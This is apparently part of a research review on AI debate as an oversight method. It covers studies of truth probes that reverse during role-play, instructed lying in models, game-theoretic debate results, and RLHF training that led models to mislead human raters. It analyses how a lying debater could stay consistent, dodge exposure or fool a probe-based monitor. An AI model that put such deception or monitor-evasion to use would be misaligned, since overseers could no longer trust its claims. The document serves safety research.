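### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reversals happen. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and balanced them so that "Yes" was correct as often as "No". They gave the model each question twice, once with each answer. They then recorded the residual stream at the answer and used logistic regression to separate factual answers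 from nonfactual ones.

They summarized the results with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

The sum runs over the questions *q*. The factual answer is *a*⁺, the nonfactual one is *a*⁻, and φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability. If the probe gives the factual answer 3 and the nonfactual one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it adds −5. If both original scores drop by 4, to −1 and −6, it still adds 5. A negative margin therefore means the probe ranks the answers backwards, and an equal drop in both scores cannot produce one.

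In the first test, a user told the model it was opposite day and it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. Two examples followed. A direction fitted without this prompt had cleanly separated true from false answers to new science questions. That separation shrank sharply after the instruction and reversed over the examples. The model's accuracy in answering general questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent. A direction separating ethical from unethical answers reversed in the same way, and Lampinen and colleagues found both reversals in another model, Qwen3 14B.

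The direction may have tracked the answer that the model was supposed to give. Training for chat rewards factual answers, so the expected answer and the factual one are usually the same, but they differ under the opposite-day prompt. To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the direction on questions with and without that prompt, labeling the factual answer as factual in both cases. A direction that tracked the expected answer would get the opposite-day labels backwards, so the regression had to find one that tracked the factual answer.

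### Conversations that reverse the refitted direction

They then tested the refitted direction during two longer conversations. One, taken from earlier research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. At various points they asked general factual questions and questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

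On general questions, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. On questions about the topic, it became negative, so the probe ranked the nonfactual answers above the factual ones. The accuracy of the model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
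| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

Some questions about machine consciousness arguably have no known right answer. Lampinen and colleagues included the chakras conversation partly because its answers should be less ambiguous, and its topic questions reversed too.

The reversal appeared from about the first layers where a probe could reliably identify factual answers, roughly a third of the way through the network, and persisted through the later layers. It also appeared in directions found by contrast-consistent search (CCS), but those directions were less stable overall, and after a conversation they often did worse than chance even on general facts.

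Lampinen and colleagues replayed both conversations from existing scripts, as though Gemma had produced its side. The results were much the same when they held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, so the reversal does not require a model to choose its own words. Model size made more difference, with the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showing somewhat weaker reversals and the 4-billion-parameter version showing little change, perhaps because it makes less use of context.

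Fiction had a weaker effect than conversation. In these tests the user asked for a story, the model's reply was the story, and the factual questions followed. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the margin on questions about its topic. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, with the same name as the model under test, changed it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. The content therefore seems to matter less than whether the model appears to have asserted it in its own voice.

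The refitted direction's reversal is puzzling because Lampinen and colleagues had designed it to survive a change in the expected answer. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the direction tracks what the current speaker appears to believe. A speaker on opposite day knows the right answer and gives the other one, while the speaker in the chakras conversation seems to mean what it says. A feature for the speaker's belief would agree with the facts in all the training examples, including the opposite-day ones, and depart from them only in a conversation like the chakras one. This would be another case of a probe picking up a character's opinion, with the model's own current role as the character.

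### An argument between two copies

The experiment closest to a debate used a script, written by a large language model, in which two copies of a language model argue opposite sides of whether they are conscious. After a few turns, Gemma's margin on questions about consciousness began to swing back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. The direction marked the answers that suited that copy's side as factual.

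Both copies have the same weights and, apart from the latest message, the same conversation in context. A lasting change in what the model represents as true would not reverse every time the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues therefore interpret the reversals as role-play, in which the representations adapt to the model's current role, rather than as a deeper change in its knowledge or "beliefs". Replayed scripts and the model's own conversations gave similar results, which supports this interpretation.

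A further test of the chakras conversation also fits it. The researchers added one exchange in which the user tells the model it has been under evaluation and asks it to review its answers, and the model criticizes them. The margin on the chakras questions moved back toward the correct answers but did not become clearly positive. The margin on general facts unexpectedly got worse, although the model still answered 94.8 percent of those questions correctly.

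The argument is still quite different from debate as an oversight method. It is a single script on a question with no settled answer, there is no judge or reward for winning, and Gemma did not have to come up with any of the arguments. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested few conversations, that they did not find the mechanism behind the changes, and that asking a question might itself change the role the model is playing.

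Most importantly for debate, they read the direction after the answer was already in the text, so their main results cannot show that the direction helps produce answers. They also steered the model at the token before its answer, along a direction that normally made it say "Yes" more often. This steering had about its usual effect after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made the model say "No" more often. The effect of steering can therefore depend on context. However, they steered along a different direction from the truth direction, and at a different position, so this result doesn't establish what the truth direction does.

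### Role-play that leaves the truth scores mostly intact

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found much less change. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin and Thucydides, through prompts, examples or fine-tuning. They measured truth scores for false claims that each character would have believed, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. The scale ran from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones.

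Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character made the model identify itself as the character 98.4 percent of the time. It raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, while statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86. The model's behavior was consistent with these scores. When the researchers presented one of the false beliefs as the model's own statement and then challenged it, the model defended the belief only 14.2 percent of the time, and it often withdrew the claim while staying in character.

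Deeper training, which taught the model a character's worldview and had it describe itself as that character, had a larger effect. It raised the scores of the false beliefs by 0.124, and the model defended them 62.3 percent of the time, which was still far from a complete reversal.

Differences in method may explain part of the contrast with Gemma. The studies used different models, and the role-playing study put the statements in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read the direction at the model's own answer. The placement of the statements is probably not the main reason, because moving them into the model's turn did not significantly change the role-playing results.

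A more likely explanation is what the model had already said. Most of the fine-tuning in the role-playing study taught the character's manner and biography, with questions such as "Who are you?" In the Gemma study, the conversations had the model defend the same claims that the researchers later tested. A debater also defends the claims in question, and does so at length. If this explanation is right, telling a model to act as an advocate might have little effect on its truth direction, while the arguing itself might have a large effect. An experiment could separate these effects by measuring the direction just after the model is assigned its side and again after each speech.

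### Instructions to deceive

In many experiments, researchers instruct debaters to defend an answer that the researchers have labeled wrong. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler case in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* They asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under a neutral prompt, a prompt to be honest, and a prompt to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labeled 97.3 percent of simple affirmative statements correctly under the neutral prompt and 10.3 percent under the deceptive one, but Mistral-7B still labeled 92.2 percent correctly when told to deceive.

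Long and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to predict the label the model was supposed to output, using the activation just before its answer. The probes worked well under all three prompts and were most accurate at about layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. They conclude that the factual signal remains when the model is instructed to deceive, and that the model switches to the opposite word in its later layers. They add that their probes cannot establish this causally.

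The experiment does not fully support the conclusion, because Long and colleagues trained separate probes for each prompt. Under the deceptive prompt, the target label is the reverse of the true one. A probe can predict this label if the model still represents truth in the usual way, since the regression only has to reverse the sign of its weights. It can also predict the label if the representation itself has reversed and now encodes the answer the model is about to give. Distinguishing these cases would require applying a probe trained under the neutral prompt, unchanged, under the deceptive one. The results do show that the instruction does not erase the information separating true from false statements, which remains linearly available while the model prepares to lie.

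The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find where the instruction takes effect. These are separate networks that describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In Llama, the features active under the deceptive prompt diverged from those under the honest prompt at around layers 10 to 16, while those under the neutral and honest prompts stayed close throughout. One feature at layer 16 was active almost only under the honest prompt, and another at layer 32 was active almost only under the deceptive prompt. These comparisons average over true and false statements, so they may reflect the wording of the prompt. A feature that responds to the word "dishonest" would show the same pattern even if it had nothing to do with whether a statement is true.

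### Earlier claims as premises

In a real debate, a model also reads its own earlier claims and its opponent's. *Truth-value judgment in language models* studied how such context affects truth probes. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B science questions with a proposed answer, preceded by premises that the prompt called correct or incorrect. A logistic regression probe trained without premises assigned answers an average probability of 50 percent when no premise came first. The average rose to 78 percent after premises that supported the answer and fell to 24 percent after premises that contradicted it.

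A good reasoner would do that too, but the probe also responded to premises it should have ignored. On average, random characters in place of a premise changed the score about as much as the premise itself did, and an unrelated premise changed it nearly as much. Training the probe on examples with premises cut these errors roughly in half. When the prompt labeled a supporting premise incorrect, the answer still scored 59 percent, higher than with no premise. The model's own assessment of the premise may have outweighed the label, or mentioning the premise may have been enough to raise the score.

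A model has two consistent ways to handle a premise that someone asserts. It can accept the premise for the sake of what follows, or it can go by its own estimate of whether the premise is true. In a comparison of two versions of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version leaned more toward accepting what the text asserted in later layers. For a debater, this could create a feedback loop. Once the model has made a false claim, that claim becomes a premise, and the next step of the argument looks more likely to be true than it did before.

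The researchers also moved premises directly along the truth direction in Llama-2-13B, which changed the probability of a dependent answer by at most about ten percentage points. Such a loop may therefore be fairly weak for any single claim, though a speech contains many claims.

*Not One Belief* (2026) found a related effect in ordinary conversation. The researchers fitted a probe to the first answers of Qwen2.5-7B, froze it, and followed its scores after the user spoke again. The scores moved with the answer the model kept. The paper also cites an experiment by Sarkar and colleagues in which two language models worked together, and an assertion by one could shift the other's linear representation of whether a statement was true. An opponent's claims might therefore also affect a debater's truth direction, as its own claims do.

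### Whether the truth variable is lost or the probe misses it

A reversed probe could mean that the model no longer represents the truth about the disputed question while it argues, or that it still represents the truth in a form this probe misreads. The reversal alone does not show which is the case. Suppose, for example, that the first number in an activation records whether an answer is true, and the second, which is twice as large, records whether it fits the speaker's position. In neutral text the two always agree, so a difference-in-averages probe uses both and points along (2, 4).

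| Answer | Neutral text | Arguing the false side, truth still represented | Arguing the false side, truth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 2), score 10 | (1, −2), score −6 | (0, −2), score −8 |
| False | (−1, −2), score −10 | (−1, 2), score 6 | (0, 2), score 8 |

The probe reverses in both cases. If the truth is still represented, a different probe along (1, 0) would classify every answer correctly, whichever side the model argues. If the truth is no longer represented, a probe could fit the last column by inverting the speaker's position, but that probe would get every answer wrong once the model argued the true side.

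Several results support the view that a model's representation of truth persists. General facts kept their positive margin in Gemma throughout both conversations, so the model had not stopped representing truth altogether. Long and colleagues could still separate true statements from false ones when a model was instructed to deceive. Probes trained on labeled data recovered most of the correct answers from Mallen and colleagues' quirky models. Joint training recovered a direction that worked for several kinds of lie.

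Fine-tuning can also change the truth direction without destroying it. In the role-playing study, training Llama 3.3 70B on harmful advice produced a new truth direction whose cosine similarity to the original was only about 0.58. The researchers had to fit a new probe to read it accurately. If they had kept the old probe, they might have wrongly concluded that the model had lost the information.

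The swings in the scripted argument are weaker evidence than they seem that the representation of truth persists. They show that the model can return to the other answer as soon as the role changes, but it could do this by working out the answer again from its weights and the conversation, without having represented the truth during the previous speech. A debater needs the truth while it is deciding what to say, so knowledge it could recover only in another role would not help.

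The main evidence that the representation of truth is lost comes from Lampinen and colleagues, who broke the link between facts and expected answers, checked many layers, and still found that the probe reversed on the disputed questions. But they corrected the probe for only one kind of role, in which the model knowingly says the opposite of what is true. They did not train a probe on sincere arguments for both sides of many questions and then test it on a new question. If that probe kept ranking the true answer higher whichever side the model argued, the representation of truth would have survived advocacy. If it failed, the truth might still be represented nonlinearly or across several layers, as some belief states were in the small transformers.

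When a model argues a side, its representation of truth seems more likely to change form than to disappear, at least for facts the model knows well. Step 4 still fails as stated, because it requires the direction found in neutral text to work while the model argues, and in Gemma that direction can reverse on the questions in dispute. An overseer who monitored a debate with a probe based on that direction could mark each debater's claims as true during that debater's turn.

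The reversal is also a problem for defining an honest debater as one that asserts only what it represents as true. If we use the neutral direction to measure what a model represents as true, both copies in the scripted argument could count as honest even though they contradict each other. The definition works only with a representation that stays the same when the model changes sides. In Irving and colleagues' original design, a debater could partly avoid the problem by choosing its answer before it starts to argue, when the direction is more likely to be reliable. It would still need a stable representation later to recognize when the opponent has found a real flaw and it should concede.

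## Whether a shared truth variable makes honesty cheaper than lying

Suppose a model has a truth variable that works across topics, still tracks the truth when the model argues for a side, and helps produce the model's output. Step 5 of the inference says that honest play is then cheaper than lying. "Cheaper" could mean that honesty takes less computation per answer, that it takes fewer training steps to learn, or that honest claims are less likely to fail when the opponent questions them. A strategy can have one of these advantages without the others. For example, a lie might take no extra computation and still be easy to expose.

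### Reading the truth variable backwards

Let *t* be the value of the truth variable for a statement, positive if the model represents the statement as true and negative if false. An honest debater asked whether the statement is true can answer "yes" with probability σ(*kt*), where σ is the logistic function and *k* is a positive weight. A debater who lies about everything can answer "yes" with probability σ(−*kt*). Both do one multiplication, and only the sign of the weight differs, so if a linear representation makes the truth easy to read, it makes the opposite equally easy to read.

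Training is just as symmetrical if *k* starts at zero. Logistic regression, for example, minimizes −log σ(*ykt*), where *y* is +1 if training rewards "yes" for the statement and −1 if it rewards "no". Reversing every rewarded answer flips the sign of *y*, and flipping the sign of *k* too leaves the loss unchanged. With *t* equal to +1 or −1 and a step size of 1, the honest debater's weight goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.88, and the liar's weight is the negative of this at each step. The two strategies are therefore equally reliable after the same number of steps.

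Developers usually build debaters from chat models, whose earlier training rewarded factual answers, so *k* might start at 3 rather than zero, and a debater learning to lie would have to bring it below zero. Honesty then has a head start, but only because of that earlier training. A network that had first learned to lie would have the same head start toward lying.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) describe a similar symmetry in *Can LLMs Lie?* They extracted a direction for lying by comparing the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under 200 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair designed to produce a truthful statement and the other an untruthful one. Adding this direction makes the model lie more, and subtracting it makes the model more honest. The direction represents whether the model is lying, not which statements are true, so it corresponds more closely to the sign of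 *k* than to *t*.

The symmetry is less exact when a question has many possible answers. An honest model asked for the capital of Australia only has to recall Canberra, while a lying model has to choose a wrong city, preferably a believable one. Huan and colleagues looked for this extra work in the formatting tokens between a question and a chat model's reply, using the logit lens, which converts activations from an intermediate layer directly into token predictions. When the prompt told the model to lie about Australia, intermediate layers at these tokens already predicted "Sydney" and "Melbourne".

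The researchers then switched off the feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) at those tokens in roughly the first 15 layers, and the model often went back to telling the truth. Truthful answers did not depend on the formatting tokens in this way. Lying therefore used extra processing, though not much. Switching off 12 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads, which move information between tokens, reduced lying to about the model's ordinary error rate.

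*Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) found a similarly small mechanism in a much larger model, LLaMA-2-70b-chat. Intervening on 46 attention heads in five layers made the model answer honestly even when the prompt told it to lie. In both models, lying looks like a small step added to a computation that would otherwise produce the truth. The step takes up some of the network's capacity but doesn't make the model slower, because a transformer of this kind performs the same operations for each token whether or not it is lying.

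Part of that step may also have little to do with lying. In Huan and colleagues' truthful condition, the model answered the question directly, while in the lying condition it had to combine the question with an unusual instruction. An instruction to answer truthfully but in French might be a better comparison. In many debate experiments, the researchers supply the false answer, so the liar doesn't have to search for one. It still has to make the rest of its case fit that answer, which is harder than reversing the sign of a truth variable.

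### What happens when a liar reverses every claim

Suppose Bob wants the traveler to go to Bali. Let *p* be "Bali is warm", which is true, and *q* be "The passport will arrive in time", which is false. The table shows what Bob would assert if he reversed the truth variable for every claim, reversed it only for *p* and *q* and worked out the other claims from those two, or lied only about *q*.

| Claim | In fact | Reverse every claim | Reverse *p* and *q*, then recompute | Lie only about *q* |
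|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | true | false | false | true |
| *q* | false | true | true | true |
| not *p* | false | true | true | false |
| *p* and *q* | false | true | false | true |
| *p* or *q* | true | false | true | true |

Reversing every claim makes Bob contradict himself. He says that Bali is not warm, but also that Bali is warm and the passport will arrive in time. He says that the passport will arrive in time, but denies that either Bali is warm or the passport will arrive in time. Negation alone causes no contradiction, because a claim and its negation still have opposite answers after both are reversed.

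The contradictions arise because reversing every claim makes "and" behave like "or". Bob asserts "*p* and *q*" whenever he asserts at least one of the two, so he contradicts himself whenever one of the joined statements is true and another is false. If statements are independent and each is true half the time, this happens with half of all pairs and with 15 out of 16 groups of five. A liar who only reverses a sign can stay consistent across a list of unrelated yes-or-no questions, but not in an argument, where claims have to support one another.

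A liar can avoid contradicting itself by working out what would follow if its false claims were true. To do this, it needs a second set of truth values for the world it describes, which it can't get by reading the truth variable directly or by inverting it. An honest debater with an accurate truth variable doesn't need a second set, because true statements never contradict one another.

Lying selectively is usually easier than lying about everything, and it is also more persuasive. Bob has no reason to deny that Bali is warm, so he lies only about the passport. This lie is harder to maintain when more facts bear on it. If the traveler applied this week, the office takes eight weeks and the flight leaves in five, Bob must also misstate at least one of those facts, each of which is connected to others. But if he claims that a clerk privately promised to hurry the application, few other facts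 bear on the claim, so he needs almost no further lies to support it. The need for consistency therefore makes honesty easier than lying mainly where the facts are closely connected and the judge can learn some of them independently.

Even there, a model might need little extra computation to get the second set of truth values. If its representations shift to fit the side it is arguing, as Lampinen and colleagues found on some questions, it may not need to work out separately what its story implies.

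The liar can also use the truth variable to decide which claims to avoid. In Irving and colleagues' design, the same network plays both sides, so if Bob represents a claim as false, Alice probably will too. Suppose Bob has five claims in favor of Bali, and the truth variable marks two of them as false. Without the variable, he might use all five and lose when Alice attacks the false ones, but with it he can drop those two and use the three true claims to defend a false conclusion.

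### Debates in which both sides know everything

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyzes a game that gives both debaters more information than a truth variable would. In this "feature debate", a list of features describes the world completely, and both debaters know the whole list from the start. The answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the features, such as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Each debater states an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time, for *N* rounds. The judge can check any one feature. Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters make only true claims about features, reasoning that the opponent could point out a false claim and the judge could penalize it.

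The judge starts with accurate probabilities for the features and updates them perfectly. If the judge's final estimate is *f̂* and the debaters answered *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first debater receives

|*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|

and the second receives the same amount with the opposite sign. A debater therefore does well when its answer is closer than its opponent's to what the judge ends up believing.

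If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, the honest debater wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone and the judge then knows the answer. With just one more relevant feature, the result can be as wrong as possible. This can happen when the burden of proof is lopsided. Suppose the question is whether all four cables of a bridge are sound. They are, but the judge initially gives each cable an even chance of being sound. The honest debater answers 1 (yes) and reveals one sound cable per round. The dishonest debater answers 0 (no) and reveals only irrelevant features, such as the color of the railings.

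| Rounds | Judge's final estimate | Honest debater's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The dishonest debater never says anything false about a feature, and it wins if the debate lasts only one or two rounds. With two rounds, the best answer for either debater is 0.25. Both know that the bridge is safe, but they earn more reward by reporting what the judge will believe.

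A dishonest debater can also use up its opponent's turns. Suppose a storm damaged the bridge, engineers later repaired it, and the judge considers both events equally unlikely. If the dishonest debater mentions the storm, the judge's estimate falls to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn explaining the repair. In Kovařík and Carey's more extreme version, a single misleading fact takes several turns to explain away.

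The honest debater does better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Each argument then shifts the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an answer is right and the probability that it is wrong) by a fixed amount, and each debater does best by presenting its strongest arguments first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge starts undecided and each debater presents up to one argument per round. The honest debater has four arguments, which raise the log-odds of the true answer by 2, 1, 1 and 1, and its opponent has one, which lowers them by 3. After one round the log-odds are −1, which is a probability of 27 percent. The probability is 50 percent after two rounds and 88 percent after four, which is what someone who knew all the evidence would believe. In this example the honest debater has the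 stronger evidence overall but wins only if the debate lasts at least three rounds.

In all of these games, both debaters know the truth perfectly, yet the honest debater doesn't always win. The outcome depends on the form of the question, the number of rounds and what the judge can check. This is a serious problem for step 5, because giving both debaters easy access to the truth is not enough to favor the honest one.

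The model leaves out an advantage that honest debaters may have in richer debates. In a real argument, a debater makes broad claims, as in the cat photograph example, and the opponent can later hold the debater to those claims. Kovařík and Carey expect this to favor whoever is describing the actual state of the world, because that debater can stay consistent more easily. The example of *p* and *q* supports their view, provided someone notices the contradiction and the judge understands why it matters.

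### Whether current models find it harder to argue against the truth

In several experiments, language models have done better when they argued for the truth or for their own apparent opinion. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. They ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models, and rated them with the Elo system used in chess. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and the difference was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that telling the truth is easier than lying in such debates.

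The advantage may come from the story rather than from anything inside the debaters. They could quote the story to support their claims, and a tool checked the quotations for accuracy. A story usually contains more good quotations for the right answer than for the wrong one, so a debater that had no truth variable and only looked for supporting passages might also do better on the correct side.

Khan and colleagues also found that models trained with human feedback often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and called this a self-defeating bias. Such a debater may admit or hint that its assigned answer is incorrect, and the judge then hardly needs the opponent. This puts that model at a disadvantage when it lies. But the bias probably comes from earlier training that rewarded honesty, so it is the same head start as a positive value of *k*. It is probably also easy to remove.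 A developer could ask the model which mistake would lead to the wrong answer, then have it write a confident solution containing that mistake.

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence that deception is unstable in current models. They gave models dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models had to recommend the honest or the deceptive option, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. They were more likely to recommend honesty when they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect.

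Yuan and colleagues also reworded the dilemmas, sampled new reasoning for the same dilemma, and added random noise to the activations while the model reasoned. All three changes reversed deceptive recommendations more often than honest ones. Models took longer to settle on a deceptive answer, which suggests that deception can require extra computation when a model writes out its reasoning. The researchers propose that honest answers occupy a large, stable region of the model's activation space and deceptive answers occupy smaller regions that are easy to leave.

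Some of this difference could arise without any such regions. The models favored honesty about 80 percent of the time when they answered immediately. If a model chose at random, with an 80 percent chance of honesty on every dilemma, a new sample would reverse 20 percent of its honest answers and 80 percent of its deceptive ones, so deception would look fragile only because it was less common.

This objection applies less to another test by Yuan and colleagues. They took the final-layer activations from two lines of reasoning that led to the same recommendation, moved gradually from one to the other, and checked whether the model's probability for that recommendation stayed above 50 percent throughout. They repeated the test with added noise, scaled to the length of the activations.

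| Model | Honest pairs, no noise | Deceptive pairs, no noise | Honest pairs, with noise | Deceptive pairs, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% | 99.5% | 83.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% | 87.4% | 38.4% |

Deceptive answers were clearly less stable than honest ones in two of the models but barely less stable in the other two, so the instability seems to depend on the model rather than being a general property of deception. The noise experiment also suggests that it isn't general. When models answered immediately, adding noise usually had little effect on honest or deceptive answers, so the difference appeared mainly when noise built up over a long piece of reasoning.

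The experiments also differ from debate. The dilemmas are about what someone should do, not which factual claim is true, and the model advises a person instead of deceiving anyone itself. All the models had been through post-training, and Yuan and colleagues ask whether that training makes deception fragile. If it does, training a model to win debates from either side could make the deceptive regions larger. Early in such training, though, fragility would hinder lying, because a debater that samples its speeches at random would keep reverting to honesty.

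Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, come closest to testing whether a debater does worse when it argues against its own view. They asked four models 300 moral and other subjective questions, repeated each question five times, and then reworded it. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's view stayed the same after the rewording. The models then debated both sides, judged by a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four had higher Elo ratings when they argued for the view they had expressed earlier.

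Another model, GPT-5, compared arguments that the same debater had written for each side and judged those against the debater's own view to be clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to include more evidence and more attacks on the opponent. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort, which may produce more elaborate arguments, as it seems to in people, but they say it is unclear how far this applies to AI systems.

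The judge's own opinions could explain both results. In debates where the two sides wrote their arguments simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a question about 84.5 percent of the time, regardless of which models were arguing. Language models learn from similar text and often share opinions, so a debater arguing for its own view may usually have been arguing for the judge's view too, and could then win with the weaker arguments. The debaters had the same advantage when they faced no opponent, so cross-examination can't be the main source of it. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring the judge's opinions and examining the questions on which judge and debater disagree.

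Two other results suggest that a debater's own view only weakly influences what it argues. When Carro and colleagues let models choose a side and described the judge as someone who would disagree with them, the models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched when given no description of the judge. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge significantly favored the second speaker in five of the six pairings. Kovařík and Carey regard a large effect of speaking order as a warning that a debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

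### When a saving in cost outweighs a gain in persuasion

A truth variable can make honesty somewhat cheaper, but the reward in debate is for winning. Let *h* be the probability that a debater wins by arguing honestly, and *g* the increase in that probability if it lies and nobody exposes the lie. Let *e* be the probability that the opponent does expose the lie, in which case the liar loses. Finally, let *c* be what training charges the liar for its extra computation, measured in the same units as the probability of winning. The liar's expected reward is (1 − *e*)(*h* + *g*) − *c*, so honesty pays better when

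*c* + *e*(*h* + *g*) > *g*

The left side is the total loss from lying, and the right side is the gain. The table uses invented numbers, with *h* at 0.60 throughout.

| Gain from lying, *g* | Chance of exposure, *e* | Charge for computation, *c* | Total cost of lying | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | Lying |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.095 | Lying |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.188 | Honesty |
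| 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Honesty |

In the original design, *c* is zero because the reward depends only on the verdict. A developer could change that by penalizing debaters for long reasoning. Limits on argument length can have a similar effect by reducing *g*. Khan and colleagues allowed debaters 150 words per argument, and a liar who uses 50 of them to keep its story consistent has only 100 left to persuade the judge. But an isolated lie takes almost no extra work, as the sign reversal shows, so a penalty on computation would make honesty the better strategy only when lying gains very little. Huan and colleagues report that dishonesty can help a model reach its goal in settings such as a simulated sales conversation, so the gain is not always negligible.

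If lying is harder to learn than honesty, the difference matters mostly in short training runs. Suppose a debater needs 1,000 updates to learn to argue honestly and 5,000 to learn to lie well. A run of 3,000 updates would probably end with an honest debater. A run of 50,000 is long enough to learn both strategies, and if the debater tries lying often enough, it will tend to end up with whichever one wins more.

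A shared truth variable can raise or lower the chance of exposure, *e*. Suppose that without the variable, Bob makes four false claims in a debate and Alice has an independent 10 percent chance of exposing each one. She catches him 34 percent of the time. Suppose that when both debaters have the variable, Alice is three times as likely to expose any given falsehood, but Bob can see which of his claims are false and manages with only one. Her chance of catching him falls to 30 percent. If Bob can make his whole case from true but misleading statements, and Alice can't show the judge what he has left out, *e* falls to zero and honesty is the better strategy only if *c* is greater than *g*.

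## What training for persuasion and for debate does to honesty

Step 6 of the inference is that training preserves the link between a debater's truth variable and what it asserts. Chat models may have some link of this kind before debate training, since those that Carro and colleagues tested argued more persuasively for views they had already expressed. But a long training run could weaken or reverse it. The effects of training a model to convince a rater without an opponent show what an opponent would have to prevent.

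### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model is trained to score well on those predictions. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared what people approved with what was correct, before and after RLHF. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Paid readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a second model of the same size wrote Python programs, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one.

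Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other on the general preferences of people who compare chatbots online. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
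|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. Before training, the reading model often made its errors easy to spot, for example by defending one answer at first and the other by the end. After training, it argued for wrong answers more consistently, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. If liars are at a disadvantage because they struggle to stay consistent, this training seems to have reduced that disadvantage.

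Wen and colleagues compared each output with the correct answer but did not measure what their models believed, so an answer that fooled a reader could have been an honest mistake with better arguments. They also tried a probe designed to detect deliberate misbehavior. It worked well on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when given a hidden cue, but it did little better than chance on their own RLHF-trained model. If that model believed its wrong answers, there was no deception to detect, so the probe's failure doesn't show that the model had lost a truth direction.

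The results themselves are also disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The figures in the table are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead people, though Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to do so.

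### Claims that come apart from measured beliefs

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, did measure belief. They take "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced with indifference to the truth. Let *p* be the probability that a model gives to a statement being true, and let *y* be 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The Bullshit Index is

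BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(*q*(1 − *q*))

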